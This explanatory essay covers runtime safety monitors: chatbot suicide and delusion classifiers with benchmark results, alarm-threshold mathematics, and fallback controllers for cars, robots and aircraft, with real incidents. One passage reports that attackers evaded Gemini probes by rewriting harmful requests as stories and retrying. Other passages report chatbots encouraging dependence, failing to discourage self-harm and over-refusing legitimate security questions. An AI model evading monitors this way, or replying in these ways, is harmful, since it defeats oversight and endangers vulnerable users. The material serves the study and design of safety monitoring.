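| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%, explicit signs only | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
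| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* mentions 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people. These estimates depend on the detector's accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of ordinary messages would produce a rate of 0.05% even if nobody had expressed a suicidal thought. OpenAI gives neither a false alarm rate nor a detection rate. In an earlier post, OpenAI said it had failed to block some harmful content because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

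Anthropic described its suicide and self-harm classifier in December 2025, also without accuracy figures. The classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide, and triggers a banner with sources of help. Anthropic's protocol for such cases also covers requests for advice on helping someone else. Such broad coverage is sensible when an alarm only displays a banner.

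Both companies publish more about how their models reply than about how well their monitors detect risk. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. The two tests used different scenarios, so length may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI reports over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations. However, the users in its published comparison of long conversations asked for self-harm or suicide instructions, and an explicit request is easier to recognise than a user's gradual decline.

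In May 2026, OpenAI reported that training ChatGPT to use context had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. When the risk was spread over separate conversations, the improvement was 39%. OpenAI also had the stored notes graded, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations.

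### The same five remarks, together or apart

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests whether warning signs are harder to recognise when they are spread across a conversation. The researchers wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse with three mental health support workers. Each scenario contains five warning signs, such as an apology for being slow after sleeping badly, among requests for everyday help with things like cooking or a message to a friend. The researchers put all five signs in the 21st message or spread them over messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, then graded the model's reply to the 21st.

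Two of the support workers set the standard for each scenario. These standards ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. The two workers agreed in 15 of 18 cases and almost never lowered the standard when the signs were spread out.

| Model | Suggested support: signs together | Suggested support: signs spread out | Met the standard: signs together | Met the standard: signs spread out |
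|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |

The standard was demanding, so a low figure in the last column doesn't mean that a model ignored the user. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs. The test also gave no credit for support that a model had offered earlier in the conversation and did not repeat. Another Claude model graded the replies, but favouritism towards the two Claude models is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because one of the researchers graded 80 replies independently and the two sets of grades agreed closely.

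Peart and colleagues tested the models through the developers' programming interface, with no system prompt and with reasoning turned off. The results therefore describe the models without the classifiers and stored notes that surround them in a consumer product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports substantially different results between the programming interface and the ordinary chat page, based on 56 conversations of 20 turns with two ChatGPT models. Peart and colleagues' test doesn't show how often OpenAI's or Anthropic's deployed monitors would have caught the scattered signs.

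Data from real conversations also suggest that models behave less safely as conversations get longer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave each model part of a history and graded its next reply. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

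A language model graded these replies too, and its verdicts matched human labels 77.9% of the time. If its errors were equally common at every conversation length, the measured increase would be smaller than the real one. But the grader also reads earlier messages, so long histories may have affected its accuracy. A service using such a grader as its runtime monitor would face the same uncertainty.

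*AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a study in which the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with suicide-related writing when the user's distress was apparent.

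### Monitoring the model's side of the conversation

A monitor can also look for risky behaviour by the model, which avoids having to infer the user's state of mind. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) lists eight kinds of reply that might contribute to dependence or delusion, including claiming to be conscious, asking the user to stay for the model's sake, claiming to be better than human company and promising always to agree.

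The cascade first converts each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple classifier for each behaviour scores that list. A language model then checks the likely cases. On replies labelled by a person, the cascade found 76% of the behaviours, and 86% of its alarms were correct. When the language model did every check, it found 78%, and 80% of its alarms were correct. The first stage removed 73% of the language model's work on this test set and 97.1% on a sample of general conversations, where the behaviours were much rarer.

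The cascade did less well on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, where about 76% of its alarms were correct. One likely difficulty was role-play, which the training examples excluded. When used alone, the language model flagged 27% of Replika's replies as claims to have a physical body, and most of those replies contained role-play stage directions.

A single affectionate reply may mean nothing, so Akpinar and colleagues do not treat one alarm as evidence of harm. In the DelusionEval conversations, the behaviours came in clusters. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as an average reply to encourage it too. A monitor could therefore count repeated alarms, although the researchers have not yet tested which patterns precede harm to users.

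This approach also protects privacy, because the monitor mainly needs the model's words and doesn't have to read most of the user's. But it would miss Grok 4.3's most common failure in Peart and colleagues' test. When the signs of distress were spread out, 57% of that model's replies helped with the task without acknowledging the distress. A reply that only answers a question about pasta, for example, shows none of the eight behaviours.

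## Setting the alarm threshold when failures differ in cost

A monitor's designer has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, and the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm that shows a chat user a crisis line's number takes a moment of their attention, but one that triggers an emergency stop on a highway can cause a crash.

### When an alarm is worth raising

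Suppose a monitor estimates that the current case is unsafe with probability *p*. A false alarm costs *C*_false, a missed detection costs *C*_miss, and a correct decision costs nothing. Raising an alarm then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss. The alarm is cheaper when

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If a missed detection costs 999 times as much as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever *p* exceeds 0.1%, even when the case is almost certainly safe. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives the opposite example, in which a false alarm costs four times as much as a missed detection and the threshold is 0.8. Elkan derives the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) and points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

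The rule assumes that the response works. Suppose a response costs *A* every time and prevents a share *r* of a harm *H*. An alarm is worth raising when *p* > *A*/(*rH*), which is the same rule with *C*_miss set to *rH* − *A*, the harm prevented minus the cost of responding. If a stop costs 1 unit and a collision costs 1,000, a car whose brakes prevent every collision should stop when the probability of a collision exceeds 0.1%. If braking prevents only one collision in five, the threshold rises to 0.5%. If the alarm comes too late to prevent any harm, it is not worth raising at any probability.

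The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the cases given a 10% chance of being unsafe turn out to be unsafe. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that a score that only ranks cases is not enough. AUROC, the usual metric for robot monitors, measures only the ranking, so even a monitor with an excellent AUROC may not show which score corresponds to a 0.1% chance of being unsafe.

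Training data can distort the probabilities too. Researchers often train robot monitors on about as many failures as successes. Suppose such a monitor gives a run a 90% chance of failing, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of runs fail in operation, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are then 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%. Elkan proves that this correction is exact if the original probability was right and only the base rate has changed.

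An engineer can set the threshold without using probabilities by trying many thresholds on held-out data and keeping the one with the lowest weighted error. Kramár and colleagues did this for their probes on Gemini. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on legitimate security questions. They had raised the weight for missed attacks from 1 because the probes missed too many. The table shows the effect on the probe they selected.

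| Weight on missed attacks | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, legitimate short security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 39.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |

The weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, then with weights of 50 and 5, one missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

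### How many alarms are true

The costs that an operator actually faces also depend on how many alarms are genuine. With a base rate *π*, a detection rate *D* and a false alarm rate *F*, the share of alarms that are true is

*πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

The inputs in the following three cases are illustrative.

If one conversation in 100,000 is unsafe, and a chat monitor detects 95% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of safe ones, ten million conversations will produce 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. About 2% of alarms will then be true. If the base rate were 0.05%, which is OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, about half of alarms would be true.

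A robot fails 20% of its tasks. Its monitor detects 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of the successful runs. In 100 runs, the monitor raises 16 true alarms and 8 false ones, so about 67% of its alarms are true.

A car's monitor that checks the road ten times a second processes 36,000 frames an hour. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 frames, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the car meets one real emergency in every 1,000 hours of driving, the monitor raises about 3,600 false alarms for each true one. Cutting that to one false alarm per 1,000 hours would require a rate of 1 in 36 million frames.

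Alarms are worthwhile on average when the share that are true exceeds the cost ratio in the rule above. The chat monitor's alarms are therefore worthwhile if missing an unsafe conversation is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to accept if the alarm displays a banner, and much harder if it sends the police to someone's home. The robot's alarms are worthwhile even if a false alarm is nearly twice as bad as a missed failure. For the car's alarms to be worthwhile, a missed emergency would have to be 3,600 times as bad as a needless stop.

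A threshold can be too low even when its alarms do more good than harm on average, because the least certain alarms may do more harm than good. The designer therefore has to apply the cost rule to the cases right at the threshold.

### Conformal calibration on nine runs

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a threshold taken from the cost rule guarantees no particular error rate when a classifier is overconfident. Conformal calibration bounds the false alarm rate without needing probabilities at all. The version that Podolinsky and colleagues describe uses the highest score from each of a set of successful runs. Suppose an engineer has recorded nine runs, with these highest scores in ascending order:

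0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.22, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, **0.47**, 0.58

The engineer chooses the highest acceptable false alarm rate *α*, say 20%, and calculates

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

where *n* is the number of runs. Here *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.47. The monitor raises an alarm in any later run whose score passes 0.47.

The method works because a tenth successful run, if it resembles the other nine, is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. Its score exceeds the eighth score only if it comes ninth or tenth, and the chance of that is 2 in 10. This is true however good the monitor is and whatever its scores mean. For a limit of 10%, the threshold would be the highest score, 0.58. For 5%, *k* would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the monitor could never raise an alarm. A 5% limit needs at least 19 successful runs.

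The 20% is an average over all the sets of nine runs the engineer might have recorded. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low, and about one set in five would produce a real false alarm rate above 30%. Because the method controls only the average, it will often exceed its target in a single trial. This helps explain why it met its false alarm target in only 57 to 71% of Podolinsky and colleagues' trials on familiar tasks, a result they describe as a false sense of safety. An engineer who will deploy one monitor with one threshold may reasonably want a stronger guarantee.

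The method also uses no failed runs, so it gives no assurance about missed detections.

### Bounding false alarms and missed detections together

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems. The engineer lists candidate thresholds and treats each as unacceptable until the data show otherwise. For each candidate, they calculate how likely the observed results would be if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. A very small probability is good evidence that the true rate is below the limit. With two limits, a candidate has to pass on both, so the engineer uses the larger of the two probabilities.

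Suppose an engineer will accept false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs and missed detections in at most 50% of failed runs, and wants at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. The monitor has scored 100 successful and 100 failed runs.

| Threshold | False alarms | Probability of so few if the true rate were 20% | Missed detections | Probability of so few if the true rate were 50% | Result |
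|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24 | 0.87 | 30 | 0.00004 | Rejected |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.13 | 34 | 0.0009 | Rejected |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.006 | 38 | 0.010 | Accepted |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.0003 | 44 | 0.14 | Rejected |

Testing four candidates gives an unsuitable threshold four chances to pass by luck, so the engineer divides the permitted 10% risk by four and accepts a threshold only if both probabilities are at most 0.025. Only 0.6 passes. The threshold of 0.5 fails even though its measured false alarm rate of 15% was below the limit, because a monitor with a true rate of 20% would have a measured rate that low about one time in eight. If no candidate passes, the method returns no threshold.

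Dividing the risk among many candidates makes each test harder to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an alternative: the engineer fixes the order of testing before looking at the data, tests each candidate at the full 10%, and stops at the first failure. Podolinsky and colleagues used this method to test 181 thresholds for VLA-TuG, but they started from 40 different points and had to split the 10% among them, so each test had to pass at 0.25%. With only 66 to 90 successful calibration runs, a threshold could be certified for a 10% false alarm limit only if it raised at most one false alarm, so it is not surprising that they could certify none.

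The two limits also give a minimum for the share of alarms that are true. Podolinsky and colleagues report minimums of 58 to 71%, but failures made up more than half of their calibration data, and the minimum is lower when failures are rarer. If a robot fails only 20% of its tasks, a monitor certified for at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detections has a guaranteed share of about 30%.

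According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), such guarantees hold however good or bad the underlying model is. A poor monitor can therefore have a valid guarantee. Conformal calibration would give it a threshold at which it misses most failures, whereas Learn-then-Test would probably return no threshold.

### Where the guarantees stop

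Both methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. When robots were given new tasks, which break that assumption, VLA-TuG's false alarm limit held in only 40 to 86% of certified trials. Kramár and colleagues set one probe's threshold on short requests. In their test, the probe raised false alarms on 1.1% of ordinary short requests and 82% of ordinary long ones.

Chat users change as well. If a service opens to teenagers, or a suicide is in the news, how many users are in distress and how they write may both change. A change in the base rate alone would not affect the detection or false alarm rates, but it would change the share of alarms that are true. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest tracking the base rate with a moving average. This suits a robot, because someone can usually see whether it completed the task, but a chat service rarely learns whether a user it did not flag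 was in danger.

Successive frames are also correlated. An hour of driving produces 36,000 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so an engineer who calibrates as if they were independent will be far too confident. Using only the highest score from each run avoids this problem, but the guarantee then applies to runs of similar length, since a longer run gives the score more chances to pass the threshold. Correlation also means passengers experience needless braking less often at the same false alarm rate per frame. If false alarms come in bursts of ten frames, the car in the earlier example brakes needlessly about once every three hours instead of 3.6 times an hour.

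An attacker can produce inputs that the calibration data did not contain. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short attacks, but 42% after Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them as stories. Attackers can also keep trying. In an early test, one rewritten request got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer about 20% of the time. If ten attempts each had an independent 20% chance, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. Such attacks invalidate the bound on missed detections, although the bound on false alarms can still hold because it depends on what innocent users write.

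### What false alarms have cost

US investigations of "phantom braking", in which a vehicle brakes for an obstacle that is not there, give some idea of the effects of false alarms on the road. NHTSA (2026) closed a four-year investigation of 695,000 Tesla cars in June 2026. It covered cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which are separate from Tesla's emergency braking. The agency counted about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates. Cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within three seconds at highway speed, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency found no crashes and judged the hazard low, but it did not rule out a defect.

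Emergency braking systems have done more harm. NHTSA received 1,294 complaints about Honda CR-V and Accord cars, and counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. A separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport covers 295,125 vehicles, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025). Honda replied that some customers might not have understood the system and its limitations. NHTSA's summary lists 475 reports, three crashes and eight injured people.

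Heavy trucks have had similar trouble. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes an investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks in which 24 reports involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. It also reports that Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks in November 2026 because their software could misjudge the radar's mounting position and treat objects in the next lane as obstacles. Soon afterwards, NHTSA delayed its requirement for emergency braking on new passenger vehicles by two years.

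None of these counts shows how much harm one false alarm does, because nobody knows how many false alarms went unreported, and many of the crash reports are allegations. The counts also leave out the benefit of emergency braking. Land Line reported that the head of NHTSA, announcing the delay, said that emergency braking "prevents countless crashes".

The reports do show that the cost of a needless stop depends on the situation. On an empty road it wastes a few seconds, but in front of a loaded truck it can kill someone. Elkan notes that costs can differ from case to case. For example, the loss from a fraudulent payment depends on its size. A car that senses a vehicle close behind could therefore use a higher threshold for hard braking, if its designers had data on how often such stops cause collisions.

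In a factory, the main cost is lost production. Suppose the robot in the earlier example makes 1,000 runs a day. Of its 800 successful runs, 80 trigger a false alarm. If a worker takes two minutes to check and restart the robot each time, the line loses two hours and 40 minutes a day. Needless stops also make a product less available, which is why Ferreira and colleagues consider the factory robot's rule too cautious for a car.

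In chat systems, false alarms mostly lead to refused questions. Sharma and colleagues list a low false alarm rate among the conditions for a usable safeguard. Their first prototype favoured security and refused substantially more requests than later versions. Even the later increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day on a service that handles ten million requests daily.

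These refusals affect some users more than others. With Kramár and colleagues' weights, legitimate short security questions were nearly ten times as likely as ordinary short requests to trigger an alarm. The researchers consider occasional false alarms on such questions acceptable. That is reasonable for the service as a whole because few users ask them, but the false alarms make the product noticeably worse for people who defend computer networks for a living.

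### Whether death, injury and distress fit on one scale

To use the cost rule, someone must state how many false alarms are as bad as one missed detection. Elkan says costs can be something other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness. This makes the formula useful in more cases, but leaves open whether a death and a wasted minute can be measured in the same unit.

A practical argument for a common scale is that every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed detection and the harm of a false alarm. A designer who sets the threshold at a calibrated probability of 1% treats one missed detection as equal to 99 false alarms. Stating the ratio lets other people challenge it. It also exposes inconsistency. If two monitors for the same harm imply very different ratios, adjusting both thresholds could prevent more harm with the same number of false alarms. Regulators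 already make such comparisons when they put a money value on reducing the risk of death on the road.

Critics can accept this reasoning and still object to adding up small harms. On a common scale, enough one-minute delays outweigh a death, and many people think no number of them should. False alarms and missed failures may also harm different people. If a false alarm discloses a user's private crisis to a relative, a benefit to someone else does not compensate the user who was exposed. The implied ratio does not show that the designer's trade-off was fair.

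Giving absolute priority to preventing deaths doesn't work either. A car would have to stop whenever the probability of a fatal collision was above zero, so it could never drive. A more moderate approach sets a separate limit for each kind of error, as Learn-then-Test allows, and needs no exchange rate between them. But the engineer still has to choose the limits, and if no threshold meets them all, someone has to decide which to relax, which implicitly weighs one kind of error against another.

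The dispute matters less where both errors cause the same kind of harm. Emergency braking prevents some injuries and causes others, so engineers can compare the injuries directly. Where the harms differ, people who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree on a range. If they all accept that a missed detection is between 1,000 and 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, they agree that the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of danger is above about 0.1% and stay silent when it is below about 0.001%. Between those values they disagree about whether to stop fully, but they may accept a milder response, such as slowing down.

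## Choosing what happens after an alarm

Slowing down is one of several responses that a designer can attach to an alarm. Each works only under certain conditions and can do harm when those conditions aren't met.

| Response | Example | When it works | How it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | A voice in a cockpit calls out a low altitude | Someone can act on the warning in time | Frequent false warnings teach people to ignore it |
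| Slow | A car eases off beside parked vehicles | Harm falls as speed falls | The car may still drive into the hazard |
| Stop | A robot arm halts as a person approaches | The stopped state is itself safe | A car may be hit from behind; a halted arm may keep a hand trapped |
| Switch to a fallback | A simple controller takes over an aircraft | The fallback can still recover from the present state | It takes over too late, or acts on a wrong diagnosis |
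| Correct the action | A filter adds braking to a planner's command | The model of the vehicle is accurate | The correction may create a different danger |
| Refuse | A chat system withholds an answer | The answer itself would cause the harm | A person in trouble gets no help |
| Redirect | A chat system offers a crisis line | The person takes up the offer | The person feels dismissed |
| Hand over to a person | A remote operator takes charge of a car | That person is alert, informed and quick enough | The danger grows while everyone waits |

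Warnings interfere least, but they work only if whoever receives them acts on them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot fainted in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A warning system detected the danger and called out the altitude in a recorded voice, but it could not control the aircraft. The instructor, flying nearby, ordered the student over the radio three times to pull out of the dive. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

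### A simple controller behind a capable one

Auto GCAS follows the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A capable controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system most of the time, and a simple, verified controller takes over when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system with the safety of the simple controller and the features of the capable one.

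*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The system runs the fast program first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change any. A check then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct no matter how faulty the fast program is.

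This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. A steering or braking command usually can't be checked this way, since nobody has the right answer to compare it with. Sha's monitor therefore tests whether the simple controller could still recover the vehicle after the command took effect. It rejects any command that fails this test and allows the rest, some of which may be poor.

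Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second controller can handle.

The simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety, so it doesn't need to finish the capable controller's task. For example, the fallback for a driverless taxi can abandon the trip. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex.

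The fallback controller must be independent of the complex software. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time. Aircraft controllers can meet the first condition more easily than car controllers because they work largely from measured quantities such as airspeed and attitude. A fallback that steers a car to the roadside has to locate the roadside and detect anyone in the way. If it gets that information from the same neural network that gave the main planner wrong information, it will be working from the same error.

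### Switching while recovery is still possible

Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 12 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 12 m to stop. At 12.5 m from the wall it can still stop, so a monitor that checks only the present state would raise no alarm. But if the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the car will be 11.3 m from the wall at the next check, too close for any controller to prevent a collision. The monitor therefore has to predict the next state and switch before the car leaves the recoverable region. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses this kind of one-step prediction.

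For a real vehicle, most of the effort goes into finding the edge of that region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that how engineers characterise the region limits how well any switching rule can perform. If they underestimate it, the fallback interrupts safe driving, and if they overestimate it, the fallback takes over too late to help.

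The designers of Auto GCAS had to time the switch to avoid both of those errors. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought that a single needless recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off and so lose its protection.

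Designers also have to decide when the capable controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the state is safe, it may repeat the same mistake, and control can switch rapidly between it and the safe controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* sets a minimum time under the safe controller. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground. Releasing control too early can undo a correct response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records a defect in which Waymo cars stopped for school buses, then moved off while the buses' lights were still flashing.

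### Correcting an action in front of a wall

A safety filter adjusts the capable controller's action instead of replacing the controller. It starts from a safe set, the states from which the system can avoid harm indefinitely. This set excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but harm is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 mph.

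Engineers describe the safe set with a function *h* of the system's state, which is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the car and the wall,

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*

where *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* is the speed and *b* is the hardest possible braking. This is the factory robot's score from the first section with its sign reversed.

A filter could wait until *h* reaches zero and then brake fully. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a rule that acts more gradually. At every moment, the action must satisfy

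*ḣ* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* is zero. Far inside the safe set, *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If some available action always satisfies this control barrier condition, *h* is called a control barrier function. Ames and colleagues prove that a suitably smooth controller that always obeys the condition never leaves the set.

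The simplest choice for *α* is a constant *γ* times *h*. If the car accelerates at *a*, with *a* negative when it brakes, the distance shrinks at rate *v* and the stopping distance changes at rate *va*/*b*. The rate of change of *h* is therefore −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*), and the condition becomes

*a* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

The filter selects the permitted action closest to the planner's request. Here, that is the lower of the requested acceleration and the limit. The table shows five separate cases, each with a speed of 12 m/s, *b* = 6 m/s², *γ* = 0.5 per second and a requested acceleration of 1 m/s².

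| Distance to the wall | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 48 m | 6 m/s² | Accelerates at 1 m/s², as planned |
| 36 m | 24 m | 0 | Holds its speed |
| 30 m | 18 m | −1.5 m/s² | Brakes gently |
| 18 m | 6 m | −4.5 m/s² | Brakes hard |
| 12 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | Brakes fully |

With *γ* = 2, the car could hold its speed until it was 18 m from the wall, but would then have to brake much more sharply. Some earlier versions of the method required that *h* never fall, even far inside the safe set. In this example, a car moving toward the wall would have to brake at its maximum of 6 m/s², however far away it was.

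A Simplex monitor would let the planner accelerate until the car was close to the edge and then brake fully. Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching can wear out equipment and make passengers uncomfortable. Filters avoid this, but they generally need more computation and a model from which engineers can derive the rate of change of *h*.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the car, which a real car may not match. For example, a real car might reach the edge of its safe set at 12 m/s, 12 m from the wall, and brake as hard as it can. If the road is wet and the car decelerates at only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 6 m/s², it hits the wall at about 8.5 m/s. If the brakes work as assumed but the sensor has overestimated the distance by 2 m, it hits at 4.9 m/s. If the deceleration and distance are both correct but the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late,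 it hits at 5.4 m/s.

Ames and colleagues show that when noise or modelling errors push a system out of its safe set, the barrier condition drives it back, provided a strong enough action is available. In the wall example, once *h* is negative, the formula requires braking harder than *b*, which the car cannot do. Engineers therefore have to build in a margin beforehand. If they design for wet-road braking of 3 m/s², they must allow 24 m for stopping instead of 12. The car will then stay safe on both wet and dry roads, but it will brake earlier on dry ones.

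The guarantee also covers only the dangers that the engineers included in *h*. If *h* includes only the wall, full braking satisfies the condition even when a loaded truck is close behind. Like the braking and separation rules described earlier, the filter does nothing about an obstacle that the perception model misses.

### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. No one was hurt (The Next Web, 2026). Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles, describing the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

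The car had already detected the water, so a better detector would not have prevented this. Slowing is a sensible compromise when a car is unsure whether a pedestrian will step out, because a slower impact does less harm and the car has more time to stop. But a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed, so slowing helps there only if the car uses the extra time to decide whether to stop or turn back.

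Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to restrict when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes, so that they would be less likely to meet floodwater on fast roads. This narrows the operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to operate. It acts before any alarm by avoiding situations that would need a good response, but it also reduces service. TTNews (2026) reports that Waymo also temporarily suspended its service in the city. In June, Waymo recalled cars whose software could let them enter freeway construction zones.

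### A manoeuvre after a collision

The crash that did most to discredit automatic pulling over happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in the path of a human-driven Nissan, which struck her and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times in the table are measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

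| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; this is the last moment at which a braking command could have avoided contact |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car commands braking, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again, towards the edge of the road |
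| 5.8 s | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent found that the car moved the second time because its software had misclassified the impact. The car had lost accurate track of the pedestrian's position, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. Its programmed response was then to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not accept the location because of a map error. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

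A much cruder signal triggered the second stop. Her body resisted the car's movement, and one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

People dispute whether the first impact was avoidable. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car could have stopped in time if it had responded as soon as she entered its lane, and that the industry promotes its cars by advertising such reactions. People disagree less about the pullover that followed. Exponent found that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating. California's motor vehicle department said that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

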